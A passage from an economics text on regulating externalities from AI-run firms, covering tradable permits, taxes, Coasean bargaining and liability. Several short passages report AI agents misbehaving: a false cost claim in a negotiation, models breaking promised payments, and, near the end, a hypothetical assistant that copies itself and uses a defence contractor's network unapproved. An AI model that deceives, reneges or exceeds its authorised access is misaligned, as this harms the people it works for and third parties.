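The first allocation doesn't affect use, because a firm that uses a free permit gives up the chance to sell it for 4, so using it costs as much as buying one. But the allocation greatly affects who gains.

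| First allocation | Each firm with a = 12 keeps | Each firm with a = 8 keeps | Income from selling permits to firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six permits to each firm | 56 | 32 | None |
| In proportion to past use | 60.8 | 27.2 | None |
| Government auctions all 60 | 32 | 8 | 240 to the government |
| Residents receive all 60 and sell them | 32 | 8 | 240 to the residents |

Montgomery's result holds only if permits cost little to trade. If transferring a permit cost 4, firms that started with six each would never trade, and the loss of 20 would remain. It also requires that firms can't earn more permits by changing what they do. If using more this year brings a firm more permits next year, firms will use more this year.

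Automated firms could exploit a similar weakness in any rule that depends on the number of firms. Under a quota of 6 units per firm, an owner with a = 12 could register a second company and go back to using 12 units. Registering a company with no staff or premises may cost very little, so a per-firm quota may do little to limit total use. If the government auctions 60 permits instead, registering more companies does not raise total permitted use.

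### When firms' needs change

Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares a tax with a quota when the government must set the rule before it knows the firms' costs. Suppose every firm's *a* then rises or falls by 2, with equal probability, while the harm stays at 4 per unit. A firm that pays a tax of 4 uses 2 units more or 2 units fewer, which is exactly right. A firm with a fixed quota of 8 or 4 can't adjust, so it goes without 2 units worth an average of 1 more than the harm they do when *a* rises, and uses 2 units worth an average of 1 less than the harm they do when *a* falls. Either way the loss is 2 per firm, or 20 for all ten.

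Trading doesn't help if a changes in the same way at every firm. The price of a permit rises to 6 or falls to 2, and every firm keeps the permits it had. But if a rises at five firms and falls at the other five, the second group sells permits to the first, and the whole loss disappears.

The tax loses its advantage when heavy use makes each further unit more harmful. Take a representative firm with a = 10, and suppose that the harm from another unit is 4 when the firm uses 6 units and grows by b with each unit after that. If a rises to 12, the best use is 6 + 2/(1 + b). The tax leads the firm to use 8 units, which is too many, and the quota holds it at 6, which is too few. The loss is 2b²/(1 + b) under the tax and 2/(1 + b) under the quota, so the tax is better by

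2(1 − b).

| b | Best use when a rises to 12 | Loss with the tax | Loss with the quota | Tax's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 7.33 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | −4 |

The quota does better than the tax when b exceeds 1, meaning that the harm from another unit rises faster than the firm's value for another unit falls. This is a special case of Weitzman's formula, in which the tax's advantage over the quota is σ²(C″ + B″)/(2C″²). Here the variance of the change in a, σ², is 4. The rate at which a firm's value for another unit falls, C″, is 1, and B″ is −b. In the earlier example, where another unit cost the residents a fifteenth of total use, b is two thirds and the tax is better by 0.67 per firm.

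Uncertainty about the harm doesn't by itself affect the choice. If the harm turns out to be 5 instead of 4, the firms use 60 units under either rule. The uncertainty does matter if the harm is greatest when firms want to use the most. For example, data centres need the most cooling water on hot days, when rivers are often low. Suppose the harm per unit is 6 when a is high and 2 when a is low. The quotas of 8 and 4 are then right in both cases, and the tax of 4 loses 2 per firm.

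Automated firms' agents may also wrongly believe that a has changed. If copied agents all overestimate a by 2, a cap still holds water use to 60, while a tax would not, and only the price of permits rises, to 6. A regulator who sees every firm asking for more water can't easily tell whether the firms need it or are all making the same error.

All these losses last only until somebody corrects the rule. Weitzman's comparison therefore matters little to the operator of a messaging platform, which could change its price every minute. It matters more to a legislature that revises its laws every ten years, because the losses from a poor choice could last until the next revision.

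### Harms with a threshold

Weitzman gives the example of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming. Near such a threshold, b is very large, and a quota is much safer than a tax.

Suppose the residents' wells fail if the ten firms use more than 70 units. Under a tax of 4, the firms will use 80 when every a rises by 2, which a cap of 60 would prevent. A tax of 5 would keep use at 70 even then, but the government could rely on it only if it knew that a would never rise by more than 2.

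Combining the two instruments works better than using either alone. If the government offers 70 permits and refuses to sell any for less than 4, the firms buy all 70 at a price of 5 when a is high, but only 40 when a is low. The minimum price prevents waste when demand is low, and the cap protects the wells at any level of demand.

Many schemes let firms save unused permits for later, which is risky near a threshold. If each of the ten firms saved two permits in one year, they could use 80 units in the next. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* recommends letting firms save permits for pollutants that build up over time, where it matters less when each unit is released.

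### What a cap on automated firms could cover

Carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that one year's emissions barely change the harm from another ton. That favours a tax, or a cap that loosens when permits become too expensive. The European Union is building such a cap into ETS2, its second carbon market, which covers buildings and road transport. The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch* (2026) reports that the market's reserve will be able to release 40 million extra permits when the price passes €45 a ton, twice as many as under the previous rules.

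A river or aquifer that can run dry needs a firm cap on withdrawals. Faivre and Cen raise the problem of separating AI from other uses of water and electricity. Regulators could avoid it by capping a data centre's total consumption, since residents lose the same water whether the servers it cools run a language model or store photographs.

Messages to a shared system are also a good candidate for permits. Suppose the staff of a public help desk can read 500 messages a day. Below that number an extra message does little harm, but above it urgent requests go unread. To set the right tax, the desk would have to predict how many messages agents will want to send, whereas issuing 500 permits a day would keep the total within what the staff can read. The desk would probably have to reserve free permits for individuals, who would otherwise have to outbid companies, and verify that the recipients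 are real people.

### A cap on computation

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi propose tradable allowances for computing. They want to reduce the energy AI companies waste and help small companies and universities compete with the largest developers. Their scheme covers inference (the computing a model does when it answers users) but not training, because they fear that limiting all computing would hold back research. Each year a regulator would give free allowances to every company above a certain size. Companies could buy, sell or save allowances, and would pay a heavy penalty for exceeding what they held.

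A company's allowances would be

A = O × B × C,

where O is the number of operations it performs and B is a benchmark for the energy used per operation. C is normally 1, but the regulator could raise it for a company that uses clean power and lower it for one that burns fossil fuels or has broken the rules. Suppose two companies each perform 100 units of computation and the benchmark is 1 unit of energy for each. Both receive 100 allowances. One company is efficient and needs only 80, so it sells 20 to the other, which needs 120.

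This rewards efficiency but doesn't cap total use. If both companies double their computing, their allowances double too, and they can use 400 units of energy instead of 200 without breaking a rule. Bornstein and Bedi distinguish cap-and-trade, in which nobody can create new allowances, from credit programs, in which total emissions can grow with the industry. By that distinction, their scheme is a credit program. They expect the benchmark to fall as companies improve, but efficiency alone hasn't reduced the total so far. They note that Google cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold, while emissions from AI kept rising because people used it more.

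Bornstein and Bedi also offer a proof that companies in the scheme would compute less. In their model, a company that performs x operations loses 1/xᵏ from the errors its model makes and pays a cost of c per operation. Its best choice is x = (k/c)^(1/(k+1)). If it can buy or sell the right to an operation at a price p, its best choice falls to

x = (k/(c + p))^(1/(k+1)).

With k = 1, c = 0.01 and an allowance price of p = 0.03, the company's use falls from 10 operations to 5. The whole reduction comes from the price, which the proof takes as given. The number of allowances the company receives is not in the formula and affects only whether it buys or sells. In a real market, the price depends on scarcity. If every company were like this one and received enough allowances for 10 operations, none would need to buy more, the price would fall to zero, and each would go back to 10 operations.

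The proof also treats allowances as fixed, although the allocation formula increases them with use. A company exactly at the benchmark has no reason to compute less, because it later gets back as many allowances as each additional operation uses. A more efficient company would profit by computing more.

Bornstein and Bedi chose free allowances that grow with output because they worry about "AI leakage", the movement of AI companies to countries without a cap. The worry is reasonable, but letting allowances grow with output removes the limit that was supposed to protect the environment. Companies could also avoid the scheme by moving work from inference to training, or into firms too small for it to cover.

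Even a real cap on computation would not prevent most of the harm that automated firms do. By the proposal's figures, a chatbot query takes at most 0.34 watt-hours. If each of the 2,797 spam emails in the Bottleneck Labs test took that much, writing them all took less than one kilowatt-hour. A cap tight enough to prevent those emails would first stop nearly every useful application.

Carbon is a better example, but pricing it correctly would hardly change how much people use chatbots. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI's 2.5 billion daily queries cause about 350 tons of carbon dioxide emissions a day. At $40 a ton, that is $14,000 a day, or about $1 for every 180,000 queries. Agents that work for hours use far more energy per task, so their owners might notice the charge. A cap on power stations' emissions would also affect these agents.

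### Sulphur dioxide in the United States

The first large permit market opened in 1995 and covered sulphur dioxide, a gas from coal-burning power plants that causes acid rain. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) describes how it worked. The market began with the 263 most polluting generating units. From 2000 it covered about 3,200 units and capped their emissions at 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level. Congress gave the permits away, which helped win over the electricity companies. Monitors measured emissions continuously, and a plant paid $2,000 for every ton it emitted above its permits.

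Almost every plant complied. Between 1990 and 2004, power plants' emissions fell by 36 percent while they generated 25 percent more electricity from coal. Railway deregulation had made it cheaper to ship low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana, and this seems to explain about a third of the reductions in the early years.

Trading saved money, though less than economists had forecast. Chan, Chupp and colleagues estimate in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits* (2017) that the market saved about $200 million in 2002, compared with a uniform emission standard that would have produced the same total emissions. They consider this a lower bound. Forecasts had ranged from $784 million to $1.92 billion a year.

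They also found that trading increased damage to health, which the permit price did not reflect. Plants in the thinly populated West sold permits to plants in the Midwest and East, where more people breathed the smoke. Damage to health in 2002 was $2.1 billion higher than if every plant had used only its own permits, including those it had saved. Chan and colleagues warn against netting the cost saving against the health damage, because the saving covers only 761 of the generating units.

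Trading can do the same in the earlier version of the river example, where a unit costs the residents 6 if a firm with a = 12 uses it and 2 if a firm with a = 8 does. The best outcome is then six units for every firm, with a total of 180. If the firms may trade, permits move to the more harmful firms and the total falls to 160. The usual solution is to require more permits per unit where the harm is greater, so firms with a = 12 would need three times as many here. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed quotas are sometimes better than even trading with such ratios.

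The sulphur cap was also too loose. By later estimates, the program cost at most $2 billion a year and brought benefits of at least $59 billion, nearly all from reducing fine particles that damage health. Regulators could see from the low permit price how cheap further cuts would be, but the law gave them no power to tighten the cap. When the government tried to do so through a separate rule in 2005, permits rose above $1,200 a ton, partly because hurricanes and damaged railway lines had disrupted fuel supplies and few permits were for sale. A court struck down the rule in 2008, and the price fell from $315 to $115 in a day. Later rules restricted trade between states so severely that permits sold for 56 cents in 2012.

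Hoarding can also cause a shortage of permits for sale. In the river example, someone who owned all 60 permits would earn the most by selling only 50, at a price of 5. Water use would fall below the best level, and everyone together would lose 5. An owner who uses no water would need more than 40 permits to profit from withholding some, so a limit on holdings would prevent this. A firm that wants to ruin a competitor might still hoard permits at a loss.

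### The European carbon market

The European Union's main carbon market opened in 2005 and covers more than 12,000 power plants and factories. Emissions in the sectors it covers have fallen by about half since then, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market cuts emissions more, but fossil fuel use rises*. Some of the fall has other causes. For example, Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, attributes most of the 5.5 percent drop in German industrial emissions in 2025 to a weak economy.

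*Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024) isolated the market's effect by comparing French manufacturers inside the market with similar ones outside it. Those inside cut their emissions by 14 percent in the first trading period (2005 to 2007) and by 16 percent in the second (2008 to 2012). Colmer and colleagues detected no loss of output or jobs and no sign that firms had moved their emissions to suppliers or abroad. The firms seem to have invested in cleaner equipment. Studies of other countries found reductions in Norway but none in Germany.

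The cap for the first period was higher than actual emissions. The price of a permit climbed above €30, halved in April 2006 when the surplus became known, and was close to zero by the end of 2007. French firms may have cut emissions anyway because they expected permits to be scarce later, since permits for the second period still cost €15 to €20. If a government issued 100 permits for the river, where firms want only 100 units, the permits would not constrain firms either, and firms would have no expectation of later scarcity to make them cut back.

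The EU keeps a reserve that absorbs permits when too many are in circulation. It has removed more than 3 billion permits since 2023, according to The Brussels Times' *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal* (2026). Governments can also loosen a cap. CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry* (2026) describes plans to let companies keep free permits for longer and, from 2036, use credits for reductions made abroad. If those reductions would have happened anyway, the credits raise the cap. By November, Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) reported that the weaker reform put the EU's 2040 climate target at risk.

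### Catch shares

Fishery managers often limit the total catch. Under a limit alone, each crew races to take as much as it can before the season closes. Alaska's halibut season had shrunk to two or three days a year by the early 1990s. In 1995 managers introduced catch shares, which give each holder a tradable fraction of the total, and the season lengthened to about eight months. A cap alone on the river would cause the same race. The fastest agents would take the 60 units in seconds, and owners would pay for speed that adds nothing to the water supply.

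In *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (2008), Christopher Costello, Steven Gaines and John Lynham studied 11,135 fisheries, 121 of which had catch shares. By 2003, the fisheries with catch shares were about half as likely to have collapsed as the rest. Managers may have introduced catch shares mainly in fisheries that were already in good order, which would make the effect look larger than it is.

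Catch shares work badly if the managers misjudge how many fish there are. Jensen and Vestergaard (2003) report a 2002 result of Weitzman's that favours a tax on the catch in this case. Suppose the managers want 50 fish to survive, believe there are 100, and allow a catch of 50. If there are only 70, the crews leave 20. Fish become harder to catch as they become scarcer, so the managers could instead set a tax at which fishing becomes unprofitable once 50 are left. The crews would then catch 20 and leave 50, and nobody would need to count the fish. In Rehm's simulated lake, 50 survivors would have restored the stock fully by the next round, but 20 would not.

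The cap of 60 has the same weakness in a drought. If the river can supply only 40 units, the firms can empty it while holding a valid permit for every unit they take. The government could define each permit as one sixtieth of a total that it adjusts to the water level, but the firms would then have to plan without knowing how much water each permit will allow them to take.

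## Property rights, bargaining and liability

Ronald Coase argued that a government may not need to set a limit on use of the river, such as 60 permits. If the law settles who has the right to the water and the parties can negotiate cheaply, they have reason to find the best amount of use themselves. Economists call this Coasean bargaining. The cost of negotiating has always been the main obstacle to it, so AI agents that can negotiate for pennies have revived interest in the idea.

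Some victims, such as strangers who receive spam, can't negotiate beforehand. The law can protect them by making the firm pay damages afterwards, but a court must first find out whose agent caused the harm.

### The same use under either right

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) describes a cattle-raiser whose animals trample a neighbour's crops. Adding a third steer to the herd destroys another $3 of crops. If the cattle-raiser is liable for the damage, keeping that steer costs him $3 in compensation. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of the steer, and he forgoes that money if he keeps it. The steer costs him an extra $3 either way, so he keeps the same number of cattle.

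The river example works the same way if the residents act as one party. Each unit of water a firm uses costs the residents 4. If they hold the right to the water, they will sell each unit for 4 or more, and at a price of 4 the ten firms buy 60 units. If the firms hold the right, the residents will pay up to 4 for each unit a firm gives up. Each firm gives up the four units it values at less than 4, so total use falls from 100 to 60.

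| At a price of 4 per unit | Residents hold the right | Firms hold the right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total use | 60 | 60 |
| Payment | Firms pay 240 | Residents pay 160 |
| Firms end with | 200 | 600 |
| Residents end with | 0 | −400 |
| Total for everyone | 200 | 200 |

The total is 80 higher than with unregulated use, whoever holds the right, but who pays depends on who holds it. If the firms hold it, the residents pay them to cut use by 40 units. The cut costs the firms only 80 in profit, so the residents might pay anything between 80 and 160, depending on how well each side bargains.

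*Applications of the Coase Theorem* (2020) distinguishes the claim that bargaining leads to an efficient outcome from the stronger claim that the outcome is the same whoever starts with the right. The stronger claim fails if the residents are poor. If the firms hold the right and the residents can raise only 20, they can pay each firm to give up only two units, so total use falls only to 80 and a loss of 20 remains. If the residents hold the right, they can get use down to 60 without any money.

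Who holds the right can also affect how many firms open. Suppose a new firm with a = 8 arrives. If firms hold the right, it earns 24 from using four units and collects 16 for giving up four more, a total of 40. If residents hold the right, it pays them 16 and keeps 8. Its activity adds only 8 to the total for everyone. If opening the firm costs 20, it should not open, but it will if firms hold the right. Coase considered a cattle-raiser who enlarges the herd just to extract a larger payment, and thought this would not affect the final outcome. That is less convincing when an agent can register companies solely to be paid for not using the river. To prevent this, the law would have to limit the right to a fixed list of firms.

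If the parties fail to agree, the outcome depends on who holds the right. If the residents can forbid all use, they will, leaving the firms with no water and a total of zero. If the firms hold the right, they will go on using 100 units, for a total of 120. Coase stressed that when bargaining would cost more than it would gain, the initial right determines what happens.

### Why worthwhile deals fail

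Coase's transaction costs include finding the other parties, telling them the terms, negotiating, writing a contract and checking that people keep to it. These costs grow with the number of people. If 1,000 households each spend time worth 0.1 on a deal that gains 80 in total, the deal isn't worth making, because its transaction costs of 100 exceed the gain.

Bargaining can fail even when it costs nothing, because people keep secret what a deal is worth to them. Suppose a firm could reduce its harm to residents by 16. Doing so would cost the firm either 4 or 14, with equal probability, and only the firm knows which. If the residents offer 14, the firm always accepts and they gain 2. If they offer 4, the firm accepts half the time and they gain 12 when it does, or 6 on average. So the residents offer 4, and half the time they lose a deal that would have left both sides better off.

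Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary procedure can guarantee that two sides reach every worthwhile deal when each knows only its own value, the possible values overlap, and no outsider adds money. Suppose the firm's cost and the residents' saving can each be anything from 0 to 16, with all values equally likely. Under the best possible procedure, the two sides agree only if the saving exceeds the cost by at least 4. They agree in 28 percent of cases, although a deal would be worthwhile in 50 percent. The deals they miss are the least valuable ones, so they still get about 84 percent of the possible gain. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when everyone in a group has a veto, the chance of agreement can fall towards zero as the group grows, even if everybody knows that a deal would be worthwhile.

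People may also leave others to pay, as Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson argued in 2000. Suppose the firms hold the right and will cut use to 60 for a payment of 80, all or nothing. Each of 40 residents would gain 4. If they all contribute, each pays 2, but a resident who stays out gets the cleaner river for free. At least 21 must join before the cut is worth more to the contributors than it costs them. If all the residents reason alike and decide independently, in equilibrium each joins with only about 5 percent probability, so the chance that 21 join is practically zero. There are also equilibria in which exactly 21 join, but every resident would prefer to be among the 19 who don't pay.

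Giving each resident a separate right to refuse replaces the free-rider problem with a holdout problem. The firms can pay at most 440 for 60 units, and the harm to each resident is 6. If every resident demands 12, the total is 480, which is more than the firms can pay, and the deal fails.

With three or more parties, a deal may also be unstable. Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen gave an example in 1981 with two factories, A and B, whose smoke harms a laundry, C. When the factories have the right to pollute, the daily profits are as follows, in thousands of dollars:

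| Who cooperates | Joint profit |
| --- | --- |
| A alone | 3 |
| B alone | 8 |
| C alone | 24 |
| A and B | 15 |
| A and C | 31 |
| B and C | 36 |
| All three | 40 |

The three parties earn the most, 40, when they all cooperate, but no division of the 40 satisfies every pair. The pairs could earn 15, 31 and 36, which total 82, and each party belongs to two pairs, so satisfying every pair would take half of that, 41. If A and C form a pair, with 5 for A and 26 for C, B can offer C 27 and keep 9. A, left with 3, can then offer B 10 and keep 5, and so on. Fast agents would only break up each deal sooner. Contracts that bind for a year would stop the cycle, though perhaps with only two of the parties cooperating. If the factories are instead liable for the smoke, they earn nothing without the laundry's consent, and stable divisions exist.

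Finally, somebody has to enforce the deal, because a firm that accepts money to give up its last four units still gains 8 by secretly using them. The pact between firms in *The AI Layoff Trap* fails partly for this reason.

### Commons that users run themselves

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected examples of people managing a shared resource themselves, without the private owners or government control that many economists had once thought necessary. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed each farmer to send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as the farmer could feed through the winter. Around Valencia, Spanish farmers take irrigation water in turn. The next farmer in line is already waiting for the water, so watching for cheating takes almost no extra effort.

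The commons that lasted shared several features. Membership was clear, the rules suited local conditions, and most users could help change them. Monitors answered to the users, penalties began small and rose with repeated offences, and disputes were cheap to settle. Ostrom also described fisheries and irrigation schemes that failed, often because they lacked several of these features.

Automated firms would find some of this easy. Meters can report water use every minute, and agents can propose and vote on rules, as they did in Rehm's fishery. Clear membership is harder to establish if one owner can register many companies. Small first penalties may also work less well on agents than on villagers, who care what their neighbours think. When the ten firms harm one another, a firm gains 6.48 by breaking an agreement that the others keep. If the others catch half of all cheating, the penalty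 must exceed 12.96 to deter a firm that considers only the next round. A smaller penalty would be enough if repeated cheating led to expulsion.

A commons of this kind protects its members from one another. The residents also need a say in its rules, because otherwise the firms will limit use only as far as it suits them.

### AI agents as bargainers

The optimists expect AI to remove much of what stops people from bargaining. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, writes that AI is drastically reducing the costs of finding partners, negotiating and enforcing agreements. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, note that an AI agent's time is not scarce in the way a person's is, so it can negotiate with many parties at once and for months. For example, an agent could have started bargaining in January 2026 over a rental for summer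 2027.

Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, gives the fullest version of the optimistic case in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He imagines a parent whose child has asthma. The parent's agent announces a charge for diesel trucks on their street, and each truck's agent instantly decides whether to pay it or take another route. If a neighbour is in labour and needs to reach a hospital, everyone's agents drop the charge. When a factory wants to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents immediately form a coalition and name a single price.

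Such agents would probably make possible many small deals that nobody bothers with today. But bargaining can also fail for reasons unrelated to time or effort, such as holdouts. For these, Krier proposes a bargaining club, in which each homeowner privately enters a minimum price and software combines these into a take-it-or-leave-it offer to the developer. Every homeowner receives the same payment, so Krier thinks nobody gains by exaggerating.

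A club that pays its members equally and needs everyone's consent can miss a worthwhile deal. If three homeowners would accept at least 10, 20 and 60, and a developer would pay up to 150, a deal is worthwhile because the minimums total 90. But an equal payment that satisfies everyone has to be 60 each, or 180 in total, which is more than the developer would pay. The homeowner with the highest minimum also sets the price, and so can gain by exaggerating that minimum. The club could let a majority decide instead, but the third homeowner would then lose the right to refuse.

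Krier also suggests that people who name a very high price should pay a regular tax on it. At 1 percent, claiming that a house is worth $10 million would cost $100,000 a year. The tax discourages bluffing but also burdens someone who sincerely doesn't want to move.

Better agents don't remove private information either, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's result holds even when communication is free. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) makes a similar point about a related theory, in which costly delay often leads to quick agreement and the remaining losses come from what the parties don't know about each other. An agent could reveal its instructions to back up its owner's figures, but the owner writes those instructions and can put an inflated cost in them.

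Current models are bad at exploiting private information. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that agents with private information made softer opening offers and conceded more, so the information did not get them a better price. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept 13 deals that it knew would lose it money, and safeguards blocked them all. Eight of these attempts came when it had the least information about the other side, five when it had somewhat more, and none when it had full information. One negotiation between GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 included a false claim about costs.

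Flexible agents make agreement easier, but their owners have good reason to replace them with tougher ones. Hadfield and Koh warn that owners who can choose their agents' preferences may choose preferences that destroy part of the gain. Suppose two agents bargain over a gain of 80. Two flexible agents would take 40 each, while a tough agent would insist on 60.

| | B sends a flexible agent | B sends a tough agent |
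| --- | --- | --- |
| A sends a flexible agent | A 40, B 40 | A 20, B 60 |
| A sends a tough agent | A 60, B 20 | A 0, B 0 |

If neither owner knows what the other will do, there is an equilibrium in which each sends a tough agent half the time. The deal then fails in one case out of four, and each owner expects 30 instead of 40.

Easier negotiation also creates new burdens. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications, which AI makes almost effortless to send, so employers have to read far more of them. One remedy is to give a right to whoever bears the burden. For example, Cloudflare, a company that manages internet traffic, lets website owners charge agents for reading their pages.

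Unequal wealth is another difficulty. Krier concedes that a poor farmer may sell a rich factory the right to pollute just because the farmer needs cash, and calls the choice of initial rights a constitutional one. Governments could give everyone vouchers for a basic agent. A reader replied on the Cosmos Institute website that a world of contracts for everything would still favour people with better agents, who might also cheat the payment system or bribe its enforcers. Vouchers would help residents who have a right but no means of negotiating over it, though they would do little for those with no right and no money.

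There is little evidence yet from real communities. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes a planned trial, partly inspired by Krier, in which an agent will introduce people at a gathering and help them negotiate community decisions.

### Contracts between agents

More is known about what agents do when they can make binding contracts. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let one agent propose a contract with payments that depend on what every agent does. The payments are automatic, but only if all the agents accept the contract. In their example, two players each lose 1 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player loses 3 and the other loses nothing. Each player therefore does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. Suppose a contract requires a player who refuses to pay the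 other 1.5. Each then loses 1.5 when only one cooperates, so each does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Both players are better off accepting this contract.

The same idea would work for the ten firms when they harm one another. A firm could pay each of the other nine 0.4 for every unit it uses, and so would bear the full cost of 4 and cut back to the best amount. But firms with a = 12 use more water and would pay more than they receive. Each would end up 1.52 worse off than without the contract, while each firm with a = 8 would be 14.48 better off. The firms with a = 12 would refuse unless the others paid them to sign. Christoffersen and colleagues allow for such signing payments, and prove that with a wide enough choice of contracts, every equilibrium gives the highest possible total. (They use a strict notion of equilibrium that rules out empty threats.)

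The proof relies on the strong assumptions that everyone can see the whole situation, nobody can break a contract, and only one agent may propose one. That agent takes the entire gain by offering the others just enough to accept. If two or more agents can make proposals, the result may fall short of the best outcome. The rule that everyone must sign also prevents free riding, because a single refusal cancels the deal. In practice, the others would be tempted to go ahead without the agent that refused, and agents that expect this will refuse to sign.

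In experiments with groups of two, four and eight agents that learned by trial and error, contracts raised total reward well above what selfish agents achieved in nearly every game. In a game much like Hua and colleagues' game with apples and waste, the contract paid agents for each piece of waste they removed. Ordinary training often failed in the larger groups because the agents settled on poor contracts before they had learned to respond to good ones. It helped to train the agents on random contracts before letting them choose.

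Language models can write their own contracts. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested six older models on a board game in which two players often need each other's chips to reach the goal. Without contracts, the players could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but on average they broke 32 percent of these promises. The rate ranged from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for a small Qwen model. When a program carried out the agreed payments, the players' combined score rose from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum.

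On boards where each player needed the other, players did worse with a contract in ordinary language than with no contract. Both reached the goal in 46 percent of games with an ordinary-language contract, 61 percent without a contract and 79 percent with an automatic contract. The ordinary-language contracts were about as generous as the automatic ones, but players who had one often saw no need for the further trades that would have got them to the goal.

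Unequal positions remained a problem on boards where one player could finish alone and the other needed help. The automatic contract raised the weaker player's score by 68 percent but made no significant difference to the stronger player's, so the stronger player had little reason to sign. Under other contracts, which let players trade points instead of moves, only one player received any points on 39 percent of these boards. This second result suggests that residents could end up with nothing when they bargain with a firm that can do without them.

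All of these agents knew the rules and their own scores. In *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024), two players instead have to learn by experience what each choice is worth to them. The upstream player's choice affects the downstream player, as when one factory pollutes another's water. If the players cannot pay each other, the upstream player learns what is best for itself, and the combined loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

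If the downstream player can offer payments, it first learns the smallest payment that will get the upstream player to make each choice. It offers the same payment for many rounds, watches how often the upstream player accepts, and then raises or lowers the offer, halving the range of possible payments each time. Once it knows these payments, it learns which choice leaves it best off after paying. Scheid and colleagues prove that its average loss per round then shrinks towards zero. In a simulation with ten choices, the upstream firm settled on level 5, the best for itself, when there were no payments. With payments, it mostly chose level 8, the best for the two firms combined.

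The simulation ran for five million rounds. With a standard learning method, the guaranteed average loss falls roughly with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about sixteen times as many. That many rounds might be feasible for servers that interact every millisecond, but not for residents who negotiate with a factory once a year. The upstream player also never refuses a good offer in the hope of a better one, and extending the result to more than two players remains an open problem. Scheid and colleagues cite a study of Danish waterworks, which could pay farmers to pollute less. In that study, Coase's prediction failed because bargaining was costly and the parties lacked information and acted strategically.

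### Damages instead of consent

The law can protect a right without requiring anyone to agree to a price. Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed set out the options in 1972. Under a property rule, nobody may take the right unless its holder agrees to sell. Under a liability rule, anyone may take it but must pay damages set by a court. Either rule can favour either side, which gives four possibilities for the river.

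| Rule | Use if no deal is possible | Total for everyone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Residents can forbid use | 0 | 0 |
| Firms can use the water but must pay for the harm | 60 | 200 |
| Firms can use the water freely | 100 | 120 |
| Residents can order cuts but must pay for the lost profit | 60 | 200 |

The two liability rules work without a deal because the side that decides also pays for the other side's full loss. They also prevent holdouts. But the court needs to know the harm or the lost profit, and it may set the damages too low for someone who values the river more than most people do. In the last row, the residents also have to act together, so free riding is a problem again.

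Calabresi and Melamed added a category of rights that people may not sell. A right not to receive false invoices might belong there. Krier similarly wants the state to prohibit catastrophic risks such as man-made pandemics, since nobody can bargain with a person who intends to release a pathogen.

Lawmakers must also choose between strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes, and negligence, under which it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shahidi and colleagues note that this choice remains contested for AI, and that a 2024 European directive extends product liability to software and its updates.

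The choice between strict liability and negligence matters for agents that can repeat a task many times. Suppose each job earns a firm 40 and has a 10 percent chance of causing 1,000 of harm, and that a check costing 30 reduces the chance to 2 percent. Even with the check, a job costs 30 plus 20 in expected harm, which is more than it earns, so the firm shouldn't do it. Under strict liability, the firm must pay for the harm even if it runs the check, so it stops. A firm that is liable only for negligence runs the check, earns 10 on each job, and has its agents do thousands of them.

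Steven Shavell explained in 1984 why damages often fail to deter, sometimes because the harm is spread so thinly that nobody sues. The spam in the Bottleneck Labs test did about $140 of harm, but at five cents each, no recipient would go to court. If residents sue over only half of the river's harm, firms expect to pay 2 per unit instead of 4, and a loss of 20 remains, as it would with a tax of 2. Courts could make up for this by doubling the damages in the cases that reach them, if they knew what share of cases they were missing.

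The cause can also be spread across many firms. Suppose the ten firms use 100 units in total and the residents' wells again fail when total use exceeds 70. The wells would have failed even if any one firm had used no water, because the other nine use at least 88. A court that asks whether the harm would have happened without a given firm's use would therefore find none of the ten liable. It could instead divide the damages according to how much water each firm used.

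Shavell's other main concern was firms that can't pay for the harm they cause. The developer in the earlier example could lose no more than 1,000 but had a 10 percent chance of causing damage of 20,000. A safeguard that cost 500 and reduced the chance to 1 percent would prevent 1,800 of expected harm but save the developer only 90, so the developer would do without it. Compulsory insurance for the full damage would correct this incentive if the insurer could verify the safeguard. The premium would be about 2,000 without the safeguard and 200 with it, so the developer would spend the 500. If nobody can check, Shavell's argument supports safety rules that apply before harm occurs.

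### Which agent, and whose

A court can't order anyone to pay until it knows who is responsible. In *How to Count AIs*, Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib imagine a person who accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up their home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheaper AI agents. Three months later, federal agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The cheaper AI agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the change.

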